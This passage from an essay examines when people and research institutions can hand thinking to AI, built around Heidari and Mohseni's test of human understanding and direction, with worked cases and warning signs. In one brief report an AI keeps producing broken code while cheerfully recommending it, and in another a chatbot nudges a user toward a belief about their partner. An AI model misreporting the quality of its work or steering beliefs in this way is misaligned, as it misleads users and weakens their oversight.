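If Eleanor takes a chatbot's word about meat, the main change is in what she eats. A government that takes an AI's word about which diseases to study is spending everyone's money. Heidari and Mohseni, who want accountable people to decide which research questions matter, consider the objection that an AI with a perfect understanding of human values could choose better. They accept that it might predict perfectly what people would choose, but still think it shouldn't make the choice:

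1. Which questions matter depends on people's interests and values as well as on the facts.
2. People don't simply discover these values. They form them, and give them authority, partly by deliberating together.
3. An AI that went straight to the answer would skip the deliberation.
4. So its choice would lack the authority of theirs, even if they would have chosen the same thing.

They compare this to an election. Even if an AI could predict the result with certainty, its prediction would not replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from citizens deliberating and voting.

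They rely on the philosopher Philip Kitcher's *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) for the role of deliberation, but it helps them less than they suggest. Kitcher wants research to match what people would choose in an ideal discussion, after learning about each other's needs, but he doesn't require anyone to hold that discussion. A perfect AI could in principle achieve that match. The claim that people must actually deliberate therefore has to rest mostly on the comparison with elections.

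The comparison is persuasive about elections. An election gives someone who voted for the loser a reason to accept the result, and a forecast doesn't. But voters leave many important decisions to others. In many countries, for example, a central bank sets interest rates. Voters could also choose to let an AI set research priorities. Heidari and Mohseni would let people delegate routine choices but not this one. Their argument seems to me to support a weaker claim, that people should set the aims and be able to reject the AI's proposals or take the decision back.

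There is also a mathematical reason why knowing everyone's values might not be enough. Suppose a country has three groups of equal size, which rank three diseases in order of priority:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | cancer | dementia | malaria |
| B | dementia | malaria | cancer |
| C | malaria | cancer | dementia |

If two-thirds of people prefer cancer research to dementia research, two-thirds prefer dementia to malaria, and two-thirds prefer malaria to cancer, then whichever disease the AI picks, most people would prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. The AI could know everyone's ranking exactly and still find no option that the public wants most. Voting doesn't remove the problem, but people can agree in advance on a rule for dealing with it, which gives the losers a reason to accept the result.

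A more practical objection, which Heidari and Mohseni raise themselves, is that the public hardly deliberates about research now. Scientists and funders choose most questions with little input from the people affected, so an AI that added up the public's preferences might do better. Heidari and Mohseni welcome AI that proposes research agendas, but they argue that the remedy for poor deliberation is to include more people in it.

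This is a good long-term aim, but it doesn't help much in the meantime. In 1990 an international commission estimated that only about 5% of the world's spending on health research went to the problems of developing countries, which suffered about 93% of the burden of preventable death. The people most affected had little say in how the money was spent. If an AI had proposed moving money to malaria, it would not have bypassed any deliberation worth protecting. A committee could have adopted the proposal, explained why and answered for the decision, which is all that Heidari and Mohseni ask of people who accept an AI's proposal. They also have reason to want such a committee because the design choices of a few AI companies could make some research questions easier to pursue than others.

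### Birthdays, holidays and jazz

In their own lives, people can hand over thinking without anyone else's permission. The blogger Andy Masley is relaxed about this, because he thinks there is no fixed amount of thinking to do and that one thought often leads to others. But in *The lump of cognition fallacy*, he lists cases in which it is bad to hand over thinking. Erik Johannes Husom (2026), in *Outsourcing thinking*, quotes the list. Handing over thinking is bad when the thinking:

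- builds tacit knowledge that the person will need later;
- expresses care for someone;
- is a valuable experience in itself;
- would be deceptive to fake;
- concerns a problem that is vital to get right, and the person doesn't fully trust whoever would do it for them.

Husom, a Norwegian researcher, agrees with the list but thinks it covers much more of life than Masley allows. Masley's example of deception is a dating app, where people want to know what you are really like. Husom extends this to almost any writing in which one person addresses others, though not to recipes, documentation or computer code. He thinks planning a holiday can be a valuable experience, and is dismayed that people now treat it as a chore. He also thinks boring work builds knowledge. As a piano student, he tried to learn jazz improvisation by improvising, but kept playing much the same riffs. A tutor taught him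 to memorize many existing tunes first, so that he would have something to improvise from. Similarly, project administration may help a researcher make good decisions about the project.

The jazz example shows that dull practice can be essential, but not that it usually is. Someone who has organised twenty conferences will learn little from booking hotel rooms for the next one. Couples who enjoy planning holidays should keep doing it, but couples who hate it aren't necessarily missing anything if they don't. Husom admits that his argument rests partly on his own values.

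He is also too strict about writing. He says that changing the words changes the message, but a patient's letter to his daughter can still be his own if a nurse helps him phrase it. If the nurse's part might mislead the daughter, the patient can tell her about it. Being honest doesn't help in the same way when the message is meant to show care. If a friend admits that a chatbot remembered your birthday and wrote the message, most people would still rather the friend had remembered.

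Only the last item on Masley's list is directly about trusting the AI, so a more reliable AI would weaken it. A more reliable AI might also weaken the first item, because people may not need some of the knowledge if the AI is always available. The other three don't depend on how good the AI is.

In his notes *What kinds of learning will be valuable* (last updated November 2025), Andy Matuschak looks for knowledge that will keep its value. When an older model made mistakes translating code from JavaScript to Python, he had to know both languages to supervise it. But the model had all the information it needed, so a better one could translate the code without his help. He expects other knowledge to stay valuable for longer. People will still want to know how to dance or play the cello, because the pleasure is in doing it themselves, and they may enjoy knowing what a four-dimensional cube looks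 like. They will also have to answer personal questions, among which he includes moral philosophy, and notice their own gut reactions, which an AI can't perceive.

Matuschak adds the knowledge people need to guide work on ill-defined problems, such as designing software or planning a city. People often find out what they want by doing the work. Someone redesigning her kitchen may realise only at the third drawing that she wants to see the garden while she cooks. A better AI could produce the drawings faster and ask better questions, so she would need to know less about design. But she would still have to look at the drawings and react to them.

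He also wonders whether people could keep a small reserve of knowledge, perhaps by studying the Great Books, and leave everything technical to AI. He doubts it, because they would give up control of technical matters just as these become more central to power. This is a problem for anyone who hopes people can keep only moral judgment for themselves. Eleanor needs to know something about farms to judge whether eating meat is wrong, and voters need to know something about water to judge a plan for a river's dams.

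### Beliefs that come from a chatbot

People can also hand over a judgment without meaning to. Someone may ask a chatbot for help with one thing and come away believing another. Guingrich and colleagues call this belief offloading, by which they mean using something outside oneself, deliberately or not, to form, maintain or revise a belief. They set three conditions for it:

1. Uptake: the person comes to hold the belief partly because of what the AI wrote.
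2. Formation: the person reasons from the belief or acts on it.
3. Integration: the belief lasts and guides what the person thinks and does in other situations.

Guingrich and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a chatbot how to word a message to their partner about something the partner did. If the chatbot only helps with the wording, the person has saved some effort. But suppose it also suggests that the partner was inconsiderate. The person then starts an argument, believing that their partner doesn't respect them, and later begins to interpret other things the partner does the same way. The researchers contrast this with someone who asks an AI to collect arguments for and against a policy and then makes up their own mind.

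Malfatti thinks people understand a fact when it is integrated into the web of their other beliefs, but the belief about the partner is connected mainly to what follows from it. The person can say what they now expect their partner to do, but they may have little basis for the belief beyond the chatbot's suggestion and the things they have since interpreted to fit it. To understand their partner, they would also need to know what the partner was thinking, and the quickest way to find out is to ask them.

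Friends have this effect too, especially if they hear only one side of a quarrel. Guingrich and colleagues worry more about AI because millions of people use the same few systems, so one update could push all their beliefs in the same direction. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't report how often this happens. They also leave open whether some beliefs, such as moral commitments, can't be offloaded at all. The trolley experiment suggests that people readily adopt a chatbot's moral judgments, but it didn't test whether those judgments lasted or changed how anyone behaved.

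### Opening the envelope

One way to find out what people value in working out an answer is to ask whether they would open a sealed envelope containing the correct one. Most people filling in a tax form would open it, because they want only the result. Someone doing a crossword would refuse, because they value solving it. If the envelope held the name of the next president, citizens could open it, but they would still have to hold the election, because part of an election's value is that it gives the decision authority.

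A better AI weakens any purely results-based reason for people to keep knowledge, provided they can tell that the AI is better. This applies to most expert knowledge and to part of Hills's argument. If a reliable AI could warn Eleanor whenever a moral question came up, she would need understanding less when dealing with new cases.

When an activity is valuable in itself, it stays valuable however good AI becomes. But that value matters only to people who care about the activity, or about someone who does, and it rarely justifies making anyone else worse off. A doctor may enjoy working out a diagnosis herself, but if an AI's diagnosis is more accurate, her patient is entitled to it.

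Reasons of authority still apply too. People can satisfy them without making every choice themselves, but they need enough understanding to use the power they keep. If no one on a research committee can follow the AI's proposal, the committee can vote against it but can't say what is wrong with it.

Moral judgment doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. If Eleanor opened an envelope and read that eating meat is wrong, she would know what to do, and the answer wouldn't spoil anything, because she could still look for the reasons. If Hills is right, she would be missing something until she found them. A better AI would make it more sensible to open the envelope and easier to find the reasons, but she would still have to want to know them.

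## Deciding what to delegate: a procedure and worked cases

Eleanor only has to decide for herself whether to look for the reasons. A laboratory or hospital has to decide for many people at once, and mostly about ordinary tasks, such as writing code or reading scans. Heidari and Mohseni offer a test for research tasks. They designed it to hold even if AI becomes more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science. Researchers may give a task to an AI if it passes both parts:

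- **Human understanding:** the scientific community can still independently understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and will keep the skills to do so.
- **Human direction:** accountable people still judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

Heidari and Mohseni divide understanding into three dimensions. Comprehension means people can explain a claim, along with its assumptions, methods and limits. Critical assessment means they can challenge the claim and reject it if necessary. Capability retention means the community can still do the work without depending wholly on one AI system. Heidari and Mohseni think people can often still comprehend AI results, but that relying too much on AI easily erodes the other two.

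For example, the staff of a blood-testing laboratory may be able to follow an AI's explanation of every result. But if nobody has checked a result against a manual reading in three years, they are poorly placed to reject a wrong one. If the supplier goes bankrupt, they may not be able to produce results at all.

The public institutions and communities that research affects should decide its goals, priorities and uses, while researchers decide on hypotheses, methods and interpretations. They have to make some decisions together, such as how much evidence to require for a new vaccine, because that depends partly on statistics and partly on how bad a mistake would be.

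### From choosing a question to training a student

Heidari and Mohseni apply the test to each phase of research, using an extended version of CRediT, a standard list of the ways people contribute to a paper. Their recommendations are defaults that each field can adapt.

| Phase | What an AI may do | What people keep | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Search the literature, suggest questions and hypotheses | Choosing which to pursue, and reading the work their claims rest on | Whether a named researcher can give reasons for the choice |
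| Choosing methods | Suggest methods and criticise the researchers' choice | Understanding a method well enough to judge whether it fits | Replies to reviewers, talks and examinations |
| Carrying out the method | Work that needs little understanding, such as retrieving papers | Work where the understanding lies, such as an ethnographer's relationship with the people she studies | Whether new researchers can do and check the work themselves |
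| Checking results | Verify proofs, generate test cases, trace quotations, fix routine bugs | Understanding any correction that changes a result | Whether the authors can explain the correction |
| Interpreting results | Offer other interpretations | The final judgment of what the results mean | Whether the authors can defend it without AI |
| Writing | Expand and polish an argument, give feedback | Working out the argument first | Whether the authors can defend every claim |
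| Reviewing others' work | Check statistics, code and references, repeat a study | Judging the central argument, and criticism after publication | Whether a reviewer known to the editor can explain the recommendation |
| Supervising | Help with work a student has already mastered | Practising the core skills, and mentoring | Oral examinations and analyses done live |

Researchers can delegate the most when checking results, because confirming that a result reproduces doesn't by itself produce new understanding. But this assumes that somebody already understood the work.

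The last column matters because nobody can see whether a researcher interpreted her data before asking an AI. Heidari and Mohseni therefore apply rules about the order of work only in courses, examinations and supervised training, where a teacher can watch. Elsewhere they test whether people can answer for the work without AI. They also propose that authors separate core references, which they have read and understood, from skimmed references, which they have only consulted.

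Their own paper shows how little this depends on where an idea came from. According to its statement on AI use, Heidari wrote the thesis, the recommendations and a first draft without AI, and the wording of the two-part test later came from Claude's suggestions. By their standard, that is acceptable as long as they can defend the test themselves.

### Findings that nobody can explain yet

Even researchers who follow all this may receive results faster than they can understand them. Heidari and Mohseni call a finding verified if people have checked it by accepted methods, and understood if members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it. They propose four rules for the gap between the two:

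1. A paper that reports a result found by AI states whether any human can explain why it holds.
2. An argument that relies on an unexplained finding says so.
3. Funders pay for the work of explaining such findings, and institutions give credit for it.
4. This work starts with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, findings that many others depend on, and findings that bear on what people should aim for.

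The second rule is needed because the first may not alert readers of later papers. Suppose ten papers rely on an unexplained result, and ten more rely on each of those. Then 110 papers depend on something nobody can explain, and if only the original paper carries a label, a reader of any of them may never find out.

People can use a labelled finding straight away. An exception to the test is needed only when researchers want to skip understanding in the research itself, for example by letting an AI carry out and interpret a whole study because a faster answer would save many lives. Heidari and Mohseni allow this on four conditions:

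- the stakes are exceptional;
- the people affected, or their legitimate representatives, decide on it democratically;
- the researchers disclose it;
- the results get priority for later explanation.

People must still decide what to aim for and what the results mean. These conditions are sensible, but a parliament may need weeks to debate a suspension that is only useful if it starts immediately. It could solve this by agreeing in advance who may declare an emergency. It should also set an end date for the suspension, which the four conditions lack, because people used to faster research will be reluctant to give it up.

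### What other guidance asks for

Most official guidance is based on research integrity rather than on the purpose of science. The European Commission published the fourth edition of its *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) in October, adding guidance on AI agents, peer review and the evaluation of funding proposals. The guidelines are non-binding, and the Commission presents them as an application of existing principles. Researchers are expected to remain accountable, protect confidential material, disclose what they did and consider whether AI is the right tool for the task.

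The difference matters if a researcher lets an AI choose her hypothesis. Under the May edition of the European Commission's guidelines, researchers should disclose substantial uses of AI, which could include developing hypotheses. If she discloses this use and takes responsibility for the paper, she seems to have done what the Commission asks. Heidari and Mohseni would also want her to explain why the hypothesis was worth testing, beyond saying that the AI ranked it first.

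GAIDeT, the Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy by Yana Suchikova and colleagues, has a narrower purpose. Heidari and Mohseni describe it as a record of where researchers used AI, not where they should have. According to UA.News' *Ukraine has developed guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in science*, Ukraine's recommendations require researchers to disclose their AI use in this format. A researcher could honestly report that an AI had done nearly everything. The disclosure would still be useful, since nobody can judge a delegation they don't know about.

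According to Heidari and Mohseni, Branas and Levine (2026) argue in *AI and authorship* that research questions and final judgments about evidence should come from human minds. Heidari and Mohseni would let a question come from an AI if a named researcher adopts it for reasons she can state. This seems better, because a good question about malaria is still good if a machine came up with it. Heidari and Mohseni also cite Branas and Levine as an example of guidance that sorts tools into categories or relies partly on AI's current limitations. A rule based on those limitations loses its justification when AI improves.

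The *Verona Declaration on the Use of Generative AI in Computing Research* (Zerbato, 2026) comes closer to the two-part test. It says researchers should keep "epistemic control", meaning the understanding and judgment they need to direct and assess their own research, and may delegate only where they can exercise meaningful responsibility. This applies to each researcher, whereas Heidari and Mohseni's first requirement applies to the community. A biologist who can't follow her statistician's part of a paper may therefore meet Heidari and Mohseni's requirement more easily than the declaration's.

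Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that an AI can't be an author because nobody can hold it morally responsible. The scientists who use it must therefore oversee it, disclose what it contributed and answer questions about the research. It would be hard to answer a good question without understanding the research, though understanding isn't itself one of these duties.

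People disagree most sharply about results that nobody understands. The bioethicist David Resnik, quoted by the newspaper Prothom Alo, says scientists shouldn't publish AI work that people can't understand, because they can't take moral responsibility for it. Heidari and Mohseni would publish it with a label. Labelling is better when others can check the result independently, as they could with the code for the Riemann hypothesis. Resnik's rule makes more sense for an analysis of patient data that outsiders can't see, since readers would have to trust authors who couldn't explain the result themselves.

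They also disagree about peer review. Heidari and Mohseni let an AI do mechanical checks openly. The European Research Council's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) forbids reviewers to have an AI summarise a proposal in place of reading it, even on their own computer, because understanding the proposal is the reviewer's job. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* forbids its reviewers to use AI tools at all. Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*, give confidentiality as one reason and admit that the journal can't verify what kind of AI a reviewer uses. Under any of these rules, an editor who suspects that a reviewer hasn't read the paper could phone and ask what its main argument is.

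Some guidance carries penalties. Mondaq's *ORI's Guidance On AI Misconduct* describes the August guidance from the US Office of Research Integrity, which covers research funded by the US Public Health Service. Researchers must disclose the AI tools they used, but disclosure doesn't protect them if the use departed from accepted practice, and the National Institutes of Health can end a grant. These penalties are for misconduct, so they don't apply to a scientist who honestly reports a correct result that nobody understands.

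### Can anyone measure a community's understanding?

Heidari and Mohseni's first requirement applies to a whole community, but examinations and talks test one person at a time. A field could pick 50 AI-found results at random from those it relies on, and ask the people who use them to explain each one without AI and answer a hostile question about it. If they could do this for 40 of the 50, the share of all such results that the field could explain and defend would probably be between 67% and 89%. That is precise enough to show a large decline over ten years, though the examiners would have to understand the results themselves.

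Heidari and Mohseni suggest the gap between verified and understood findings as one indicator of how much a field depends on AI, but this could easily mislead. If researchers understand all 1,000 findings in their field and a company releases 706 more that nobody can explain, the understood share falls from 100% to 59%, although nobody understands any less. Counting the important arguments that rely on unexplained findings would be more useful.

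The test can also fail when applied to one decision at a time. If 200 laboratories can do a difficult analysis and one of them hands it to an AI, the community still has 199 that can do it, so the delegation passes the test. But the other 199 can reason the same way, until no laboratory can do the analysis. To prevent this, each laboratory should ask what would happen if the others also delegated it.

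### Who pays, and whether companies will comply

Heidari and Mohseni want early-career researchers to practise the core skills without AI until they are competent. These researchers also have the least secure jobs. If one doctoral student spends six months learning to do her own analyses and finishes with three papers, while another relies on AI and finishes with five, a hiring committee that counts papers will choose the second.

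They are aware of this, and would have committees judge a few works chosen by the candidate, doctoral programmes test skills directly, and funders pay for time spent mentoring. They would also limit how many papers each author may submit, so that reviewers have time to read them. But a student can't make any of these changes herself. A university that requires her to work without AI should extend her funding to cover the extra time, because otherwise she would be paying for something that mainly benefits the field.

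AI companies can ignore most of this. Heidari and Mohseni accept that the scientific community's norms don't bind companies in the same way. By their standard, companies should release results openly, with machine-checkable proofs, and no faster than people can examine them. OpenAI released its October manuscripts openly, many with Lean proofs, but faster than people could examine them. According to Prothom Alo, the company claims no academic credit for the manuscripts and has asked scientists to help review and understand them.

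Companies have some reason to help with this. Mathematicians are more likely to praise a result they can follow, and praise attracts customers and staff. But a company gets most of the publicity on the day it announces a result, and if it waits, other people may explain the result for free. Heidari and Mohseni suggest publicly governed or open models, so that science depends less on a few suppliers. Buyers also have some power. A hospital could refuse to sign a contract unless it can test the system itself, is told about every update and can return to the previous version.

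### Six questions to ask in order

The two-part test is easier to use as a series of questions. This order begins with the ones that can settle a case quickly:

1. What is the work for? If the purpose is for somebody to learn it, or to have done it personally, that person should do it.
2. Does it settle what people should aim for, or what a result means for them? If so, an AI may make proposals, but a named person decides, gives reasons and can refuse.
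3. How would anyone find out that the AI was wrong without asking the same AI? If they couldn't, they should delegate only where mistakes are cheap.
4. Who could still explain and defend the result? If nobody could, it needs a label, and someone should decide whether explaining it is worth the cost.
5. If everyone in the same position delegated this, who would still have the skill in ten years?
6. What record will people keep, and what would make them take the work back?

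Trattner (2026) proposes in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* that researchers keep a short note, as they work, of which choices an AI shaped. They could leave things out, but a dated note due around the time of a choice makes it harder to invent convincing reasons for that choice months later.

### Screening 8,000 abstracts

Suppose a team is reviewing whether exercise prevents falls in older people. A search finds 8,000 abstracts, of which perhaps 200 are relevant. The review is for doctors and patients, and nobody needs practice at screening abstracts. Heidari and Mohseni say that in a systematic review of a well-structured literature, the understanding lies mainly in bringing the studies together, so an AI may do the screening.

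People still have to decide which studies count as relevant. If the team leaves out studies of people with dementia, the review may be little use to many of the people most likely to fall. That is a choice about whom the review should help, so a named researcher should make it and explain it in the paper.

Checking the AI is harder than it looks. Say it keeps 500 abstracts and rejects 7,500. Even if the team rereads 300 of the rejected ones, chosen at random, and finds nothing relevant, the AI could still have wrongly rejected up to about 1% of the 7,500. That would be 75 studies, more than a third of the relevant ones.

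A better check is to collect 100 relevant studies from older reviews and reference lists, and see how many the AI kept. If it kept 97, it probably misses between 1% and 8% of such studies. The team should then read the three it missed. If all three are about tai chi and never use the word "exercise", the instructions need changing. (Studies in older reviews may be easier to find than obscure ones, so the real figure could be worse.)

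The team can keep the skill with little effort by having a new member screen a few hundred abstracts by hand. She will learn what the literature looks like, and her decisions will give the team another way to test the AI. The team should then delegate the rest of the screening and spend the time saved reading the studies the AI kept.

### Grace's interviews

Grace is a doctoral student in sociology who has to mark the themes in 40 interviews with delivery riders. An AI could do all 40 in minutes.

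In *AI Sprints*, Berry (2025) describes how an AI given interviews like these may suggest themes such as "job insecurity", "financial stress" and "work-life balance". These sound sensible, but they may reflect the management consultancy and self-help books in its training data and leave out questions about power that a critical sociologist would ask. Errors in the AI's code may crash the program, but poor themes still produce a plausible chapter. Berry offers this as an example and did not test it in an experiment. Grace could just as easily take her themes uncritically from her supervisor, and in either case she needs to be able to say why she chose them.

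The first question almost settles Grace's case, because a doctorate is supposed to teach her to analyse data. Sociology would lose nothing if only Grace never learned, but it would suffer if no student did. Kuhn and colleagues imagine a graduate student whose AI-drafted article reads well, but who struggles to defend its main argument when questioned. They think it is usually harmless to hand over routine work that isn't central to the task. Grace can let an AI transcribe her recordings if she checks the transcripts, but she should work out the themes herself.

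She could start by marking ten interviews alone and writing a definition of each theme. Then she can have an AI mark the same ten and see where its marks differ from hers. She shouldn't rely on the overall rate of agreement. If she found "fear of the app" in 20 of 400 passages, an AI that never marked that theme would still agree with her 95% of the time. She needs to look at those 20 passages, along with any the AI marked and she didn't.

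Heidari and Mohseni's criterion is whether senior researchers judge her competent, not how many interviews she has marked. Her supervisor could ask her to analyse a new transcript aloud, without AI. If she does this well, an AI can mark the other 30 interviews while she checks its work and decides what the themes mean. An experienced sociologist with the same data might reasonably have delegated the marking much sooner.

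### A drug that nobody can explain

Suppose an AI proposes a drug for heart failure. In a trial with 4,000 patients, 10% of those on a placebo die within two years, compared with 7% of those on the drug. Nobody knows how the drug works.

Patients want the drug because it may keep them alive, and the trial is good evidence that it does. With 2,000 people in each group, the true reduction in the death rate is probably between 1.3 and 4.7 percentage points. Doctors counted the deaths, so the evidence doesn't depend on the AI being right. Regulators and patients have to decide whether the benefit is worth the side effects, and they can do that without knowing how the drug works.

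Doctors should therefore use the drug, with a label saying that the reason it works is unknown. Knowing the mechanism might let them predict whether it is safe for children or alongside a common blood-pressure pill. Without that knowledge, they should be slow to give it to patients unlike those in the trial, and should record what happens when they do. They should also agree in advance who can stop its use if deaths among treated patients rise.

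Explaining how the drug works should get priority because many lives depend on it. In the meantime, a scientist might argue that heart failure must involve inflammation because an AI predicted that the drug would reduce inflammation. That scientist should say that nobody has confirmed the drug works this way.

The researchers didn't need the emergency exception, because they understood their trial even though they didn't understand the drug. They would have needed it if they had let an AI design the trial, analyse the data and decide what the results meant, with nobody able to follow its reasoning.

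### What it is worth to keep an expert

In all three cases, someone has to be able to notice a mistake, and keeping people who can do so costs money. The figures in the following example are invented.

An organisation makes 1,000 decisions a year with an AI that is wrong 0.5% of the time, or five times a year. Experts would catch 80% of these errors (four), and other staff would catch 20% (one). Each missed error costs $50,000, so keeping the experts would save $150,000 a year by catching three more errors.

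| AI error rate | Errors a year | Extra errors experts catch | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 12 | $600,000 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 3 | $150,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.6 | $30,000 |
| 0.05% | 0.5 | 0.3 | $15,000 |

If the experts cost $100,000 a year more than other staff, they are worth keeping on these grounds only while the AI's error rate is above about 0.33%. The difference of 60 points may be optimistic. In Dratsch's study, the most experienced radiologists did only 26 points better than the least experienced when they saw wrong suggestions. With that difference, the saving at an error rate of 0.5% is only $65,000. Experts may also reject some correct answers, which costs money.

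However, an average loss of $50,000 may not reflect the risk of a rare disaster. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an error that costs $100 million, and experts are 60 percentage points more likely to catch it, they are worth another $60,000 a year. Nobody can estimate such a chance well from a few years of ordinary decisions.

The sum covers only one practical use of understanding, catching errors in a known kind of decision. It leaves out what experts do when conditions change, when the AI is unavailable, or when a new colleague needs a teacher. It also leaves out the value of understanding for its own sake and people's ability to contest decisions made about them. Unlike the saving in the table, these last two reasons for understanding don't shrink as the AI improves.

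### Signs that a delegation has gone wrong

An organisation may answer all six questions well and still find a year later that people have stopped thinking about the work. Some signs are easy to notice:

- Reviewers can't state a paper's main argument without looking at a summary.
- During an outage, staff can't do essential work at all, even slowly.
- A student's written work is much better than her answers to questions about it.
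- Nobody can remember rejecting one of the AI's proposals.
- Customers, opponents or other outsiders find most of the errors.
- Everyone who can do the work alone learned it before the AI arrived.
- A failing project continues because the AI keeps suggesting another fix.
- People defend the system by naming its maker or its test score, but can't describe a case in which it would fail.

Berry experienced the failing project himself while building a piece of software. An AI kept producing increasingly complicated and broken code, with cheerful recommendations to use it, which encouraged him to persist with a plan that could not work. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, describes something like the last sign. Scientists who use AI as a measuring instrument often trust it because of an institution's reputation, earlier use or reported performance, without understanding its built-in assumptions.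 This can be reasonable, as when Dora relied on AlphaFold2's results in CASP. It becomes a bad sign when nobody knows which cases the tests left out.

A team that never rejects a proposal may have a very good AI or may be missing errors. If earlier tests showed that the AI is wrong 2% of the time, 500 decisions should contain about ten errors, and a team that approved all 500 has almost certainly missed some. A manager can check whether the team catches errors by slipping in a few proposals with known mistakes, as long as someone removes them before they do any harm.

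Outages are also easy to rehearse. The blood-testing laboratory could switch off its AI for an hour on a quiet afternoon, with someone ready to switch it back on, and give the staff twenty old samples with known results. If the staff take three times as long but get the results right, the AI is saving them time. If they can't tell which patient needs a doctor immediately, they should start practising before the next real outage.
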